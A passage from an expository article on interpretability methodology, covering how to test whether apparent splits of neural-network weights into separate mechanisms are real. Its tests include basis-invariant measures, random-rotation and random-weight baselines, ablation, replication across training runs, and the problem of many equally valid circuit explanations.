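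Another measure uses the covariance matrix C of the inputs. If W₁ contains the rows of one group, the group's outputs have covariance W₁CW₁ᵀ, which is the same in every input basis because the changes to W₁ and C cancel. The square roots of its eigenvalues can replace the singular values. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1 in the original units, the square roots are 2.24 and 0.013. If x₂ instead has a standard deviation of 100, they are 2.30 and 1.30. Whether the near-split is a good description then depends on how much x₂ varies, as it should.

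Averages can still hide rare cases. If x₂ equals 100 on one input in a million and zero on the rest, its standard deviation is only 0.1, so the near-split looks excellent. But on that one input, x₂ shifts output 1 by 1 and output 2 by −1.

A third option is to delete the two small entries, which makes the split exact, and measure how much the network's final predictions change. Changes of basis that preserve the network's function do not affect the result, provided the analyst deletes the same part of the map in each basis. This is the most relevant measure for anyone who wants to edit the network, but it requires running the network for every candidate split, and it too depends on the inputs.

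One can also use a measure that does not depend on units. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse that is Consistent with Respect to Diagonal Transformations* (2026) defines unit-invariant singular values, which stay the same when we rescale any input or output. For the first group of the altered M, both values are about 1.46, so they do not indicate a near-split. They would detect rows such as (1, 0.01) and (2, 0.0201), whose entries are almost proportional and therefore remain so in any units.

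Unlike ordinary singular values, these change under rotation, so they are unsuitable for the residual stream. The same paper also defines a mixed version that stays the same when the outputs are rescaled or the inputs are rotated. These are the changes one can freely make to W_in in a ReLU network, so the mixed version is suited to finding groups of neurons that read almost the same directions.

Whatever the measure, a near-split is more convincing if it holds over a wide range of tolerances. In the original units, any cutoff between 0.013 and 2.24 gives the first group a rank of one. After the change of units, only cutoffs between 1.30 and 2.30 do.

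### Compare the score with those of random rotations

Rotating the residual stream tests whether a method depends on arbitrary coordinates. We can also rotate coordinates that the network fixes, such as neurons, to test whether they are better than other directions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general recipe for such comparisons. Run the whole method on B randomised versions, score each result, and compute

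p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 2 of 100 rotations score at least as well as the neurons, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With only 20 rotations, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Random rotations take little compute, because the analyst can often reuse stored activations.

The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who tries 1,000 candidate splits at a threshold of 0.05 should likewise expect about 50 to pass by chance. Repeating the entire search on every rotated version and comparing the best split from each corrects for this.

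A low p-value is also weak evidence that an advantage is large. In the rotation test on twelve language models, the stored coordinates of the stream did better in every comparison between models, but only slightly.

### Repeat on a network with random weights

Neurons can outperform rotated directions even in an untrained network, so the next comparison is with a network that has the same architecture but random weights.

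*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this test to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream of the trained network and of several randomised versions. One version replaced every weight matrix with normally distributed numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the network before training. As a control, they fed the trained network a new random vector for every token, so a word had no consistent representation.

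A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a piece of text were the ones where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, the trained networks scored higher.

The features differed, though, in how many tokens they responded to. In randomised networks, each feature tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety. A random network passes on some of the structure of its input, so a feature for a single word can be easy to describe even when it reflects no learned computation. The difference showed up in a simple count of how widely activity spread over tokens, but not in the description score.

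*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Each feature's write direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction during training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, against 0.72. A similarity of 0.8 still lets training change a direction considerably, since up to 36 percent of its squared length can be new. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. But the best single feature still detected a given concept about as well as before, since some of the tens of thousands of random directions will match almost any concept.

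Their experiment on artificial data is more direct because the true directions were known. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

The choice of random baseline should match the claim. *Dead Salmons* trained simple classifiers to detect a review's sentiment from the activations of the language model BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing on every layer, but the results on each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Another experiment predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, using a baseline that randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained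 embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location. With random blocks, this fell to about 38 percent by the last layer, where the trained model did clearly better. Randomising the embeddings too would have made information already in them look like the blocks' contribution.

A split in a weight matrix should be compared with a baseline that keeps any feature that might produce a split by itself. For example, a heavily pruned matrix has many zeros. If a large square matrix averages less than one nonzero entry per row, its graph splits into many disconnected pieces even when those entries are placed at random. The analyst should therefore compare a pruned matrix with matrices that have the same number of zeros in random positions.

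Failing this test does not make a split false. It only means that the split tells us nothing about training.

### Remove one mechanism

If mechanisms are independent, deleting one should not change what the others do. An exact split passes this test by definition at the matrix's own outputs, so the test is informative only later in the network. The analyst could check whether the deletion changes the model's predictions on text for which only the other mechanisms should matter. The predictions will probably change somewhat even if the mechanisms are independent, because deleting anything that writes to the residual stream changes the stream's length, and the next normalisation then rescales everything else. A reasonable baseline is the effect of deleting a random part of the matrix that contributes equally to the length of the output.

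The analyst should measure these effects rather than estimate them from gradients. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared measured effects with a common gradient estimate in a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five trained copies. In Pythia-70M it was 0.05. Near the end of training, the gradient is small and noisy, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as a deletion.

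McCann then used a more elaborate estimate that adds up gradients along a path from the deleted state to the normal one. Its correlation with the measured effects was above 0.9995, but McCann points out that the two quantities are mathematically the same, so the agreement only confirms that the computation was correct. For a real test, McCann applied one copy's predictions to another. Those correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the 0.99 threshold set beforehand.

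Deletion can also miss a dependence, because networks have backups. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, both copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, since B still carries X, so A looks irrelevant. But if X is 0 and we set A to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1. An analyst should therefore also switch a mechanism on where it would normally be off, for example by copying its activity from another input.

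### Repeat across random starts and settings

The simplest check is to rerun the method on the same network with different random starts, data and tolerances. A split that appears in every run is stable, though not necessarily right. If the split changes between runs, the search may have failed, or several splits may be equally good.

Repeating the analysis on a separately trained network is more demanding, because the two networks need not use the same free coordinates. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one copy of a model and applied them to another, where they reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between the two residual streams, which brought the share of variance explained within 0.025 of its value on the original copy. The result held for the bracket model and for nine separately trained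 copies of Pythia-70M. Without the rotation, an analyst would have wrongly concluded that the copies had nothing in common.

McCann's evidence does not establish the further claim that the rotations are uniformly random. Their distance from the identity and their eigenvalues match those of random rotations, but a cyclic shift that moves each of 512 coordinates one place along has the same distance, and its eigenvalues are also evenly spread around the unit circle. In the rotation test on twelve language models, copies of one model matched slightly better in their stored coordinates than in rotated ones, so the relation between copies is probably close to random but not completely random.

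McCann also found, puzzlingly, that the autoencoders' write directions for different copies of Pythia-70M had an average best similarity above 0.9, when a random rotation in 512 dimensions should bring it below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started with the same random directions and hardly moved. Korznikov and colleagues observed that such directions do stay close to where they start. If so, the high similarity is itself an artefact, and comparing directions can mislead unless one also checks that they work.

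The alignment must not be too flexible either. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so the analyst should fit it on one set of texts and test it on another. In a ReLU network, the alignment should only reorder and rescale the neurons.

### A split that passes may still be irrelevant, or one of many

A split can be exact, stable and independent of the basis without mattering to the network's behaviour. It may lie in a part of the matrix that ordinary inputs never use. In the small language model that researchers decomposed into rank-one parts, one query matrix had very few parts in regular use, so whether most of its directions split would have little effect on the output. If neither deleting a mechanism nor switching it on changes the network's behaviour, the split describes the weights but doesn't help explain what the network does.

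Several incompatible explanations can also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it for explanations in two ways.

One search found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. The researchers then assigned a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit, in every way consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

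The other search started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate values. A match had to hold when the researchers copied those values from one input to another. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logical operation also had multiple explanations.

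These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. In one circuit that the paper lists in full, two interpretations differ only in whether the output neuron computes "not A" or "B and not A". These give different answers only when A and B are both 0, which never happens in that circuit. Other interpretations differ more seriously, since they place the same step in different neurons or involve different steps.

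The neuron basis was fixed throughout, so none of this comes from a choice of coordinates. Requiring the split to survive every free change of basis would not have removed any of these explanations. The rank condition does give a unique finest split, but only because it tests one narrow property of a single matrix. Even for a single matrix, the split depends on the criterion. The matrix T, for example, has more mechanisms under some of Matthes and colleagues' criteria than under others.

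Preferring the simplest explanation does not always leave only one. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. In the example of the two copying units, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally small, and exchanging the units leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the units alike can choose between the circuits. Setting A and B individually distinguishes the explanations, because each small circuit then makes a wrong prediction and only the circuit with both units gets every case right.

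Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control behaviour. That is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. But two explanations that fit the normal behaviour equally well can predict different effects from deleting a mechanism, and someone who plans to delete it needs to know what will happen. The analyst should look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, and try it. If there is no such intervention, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.
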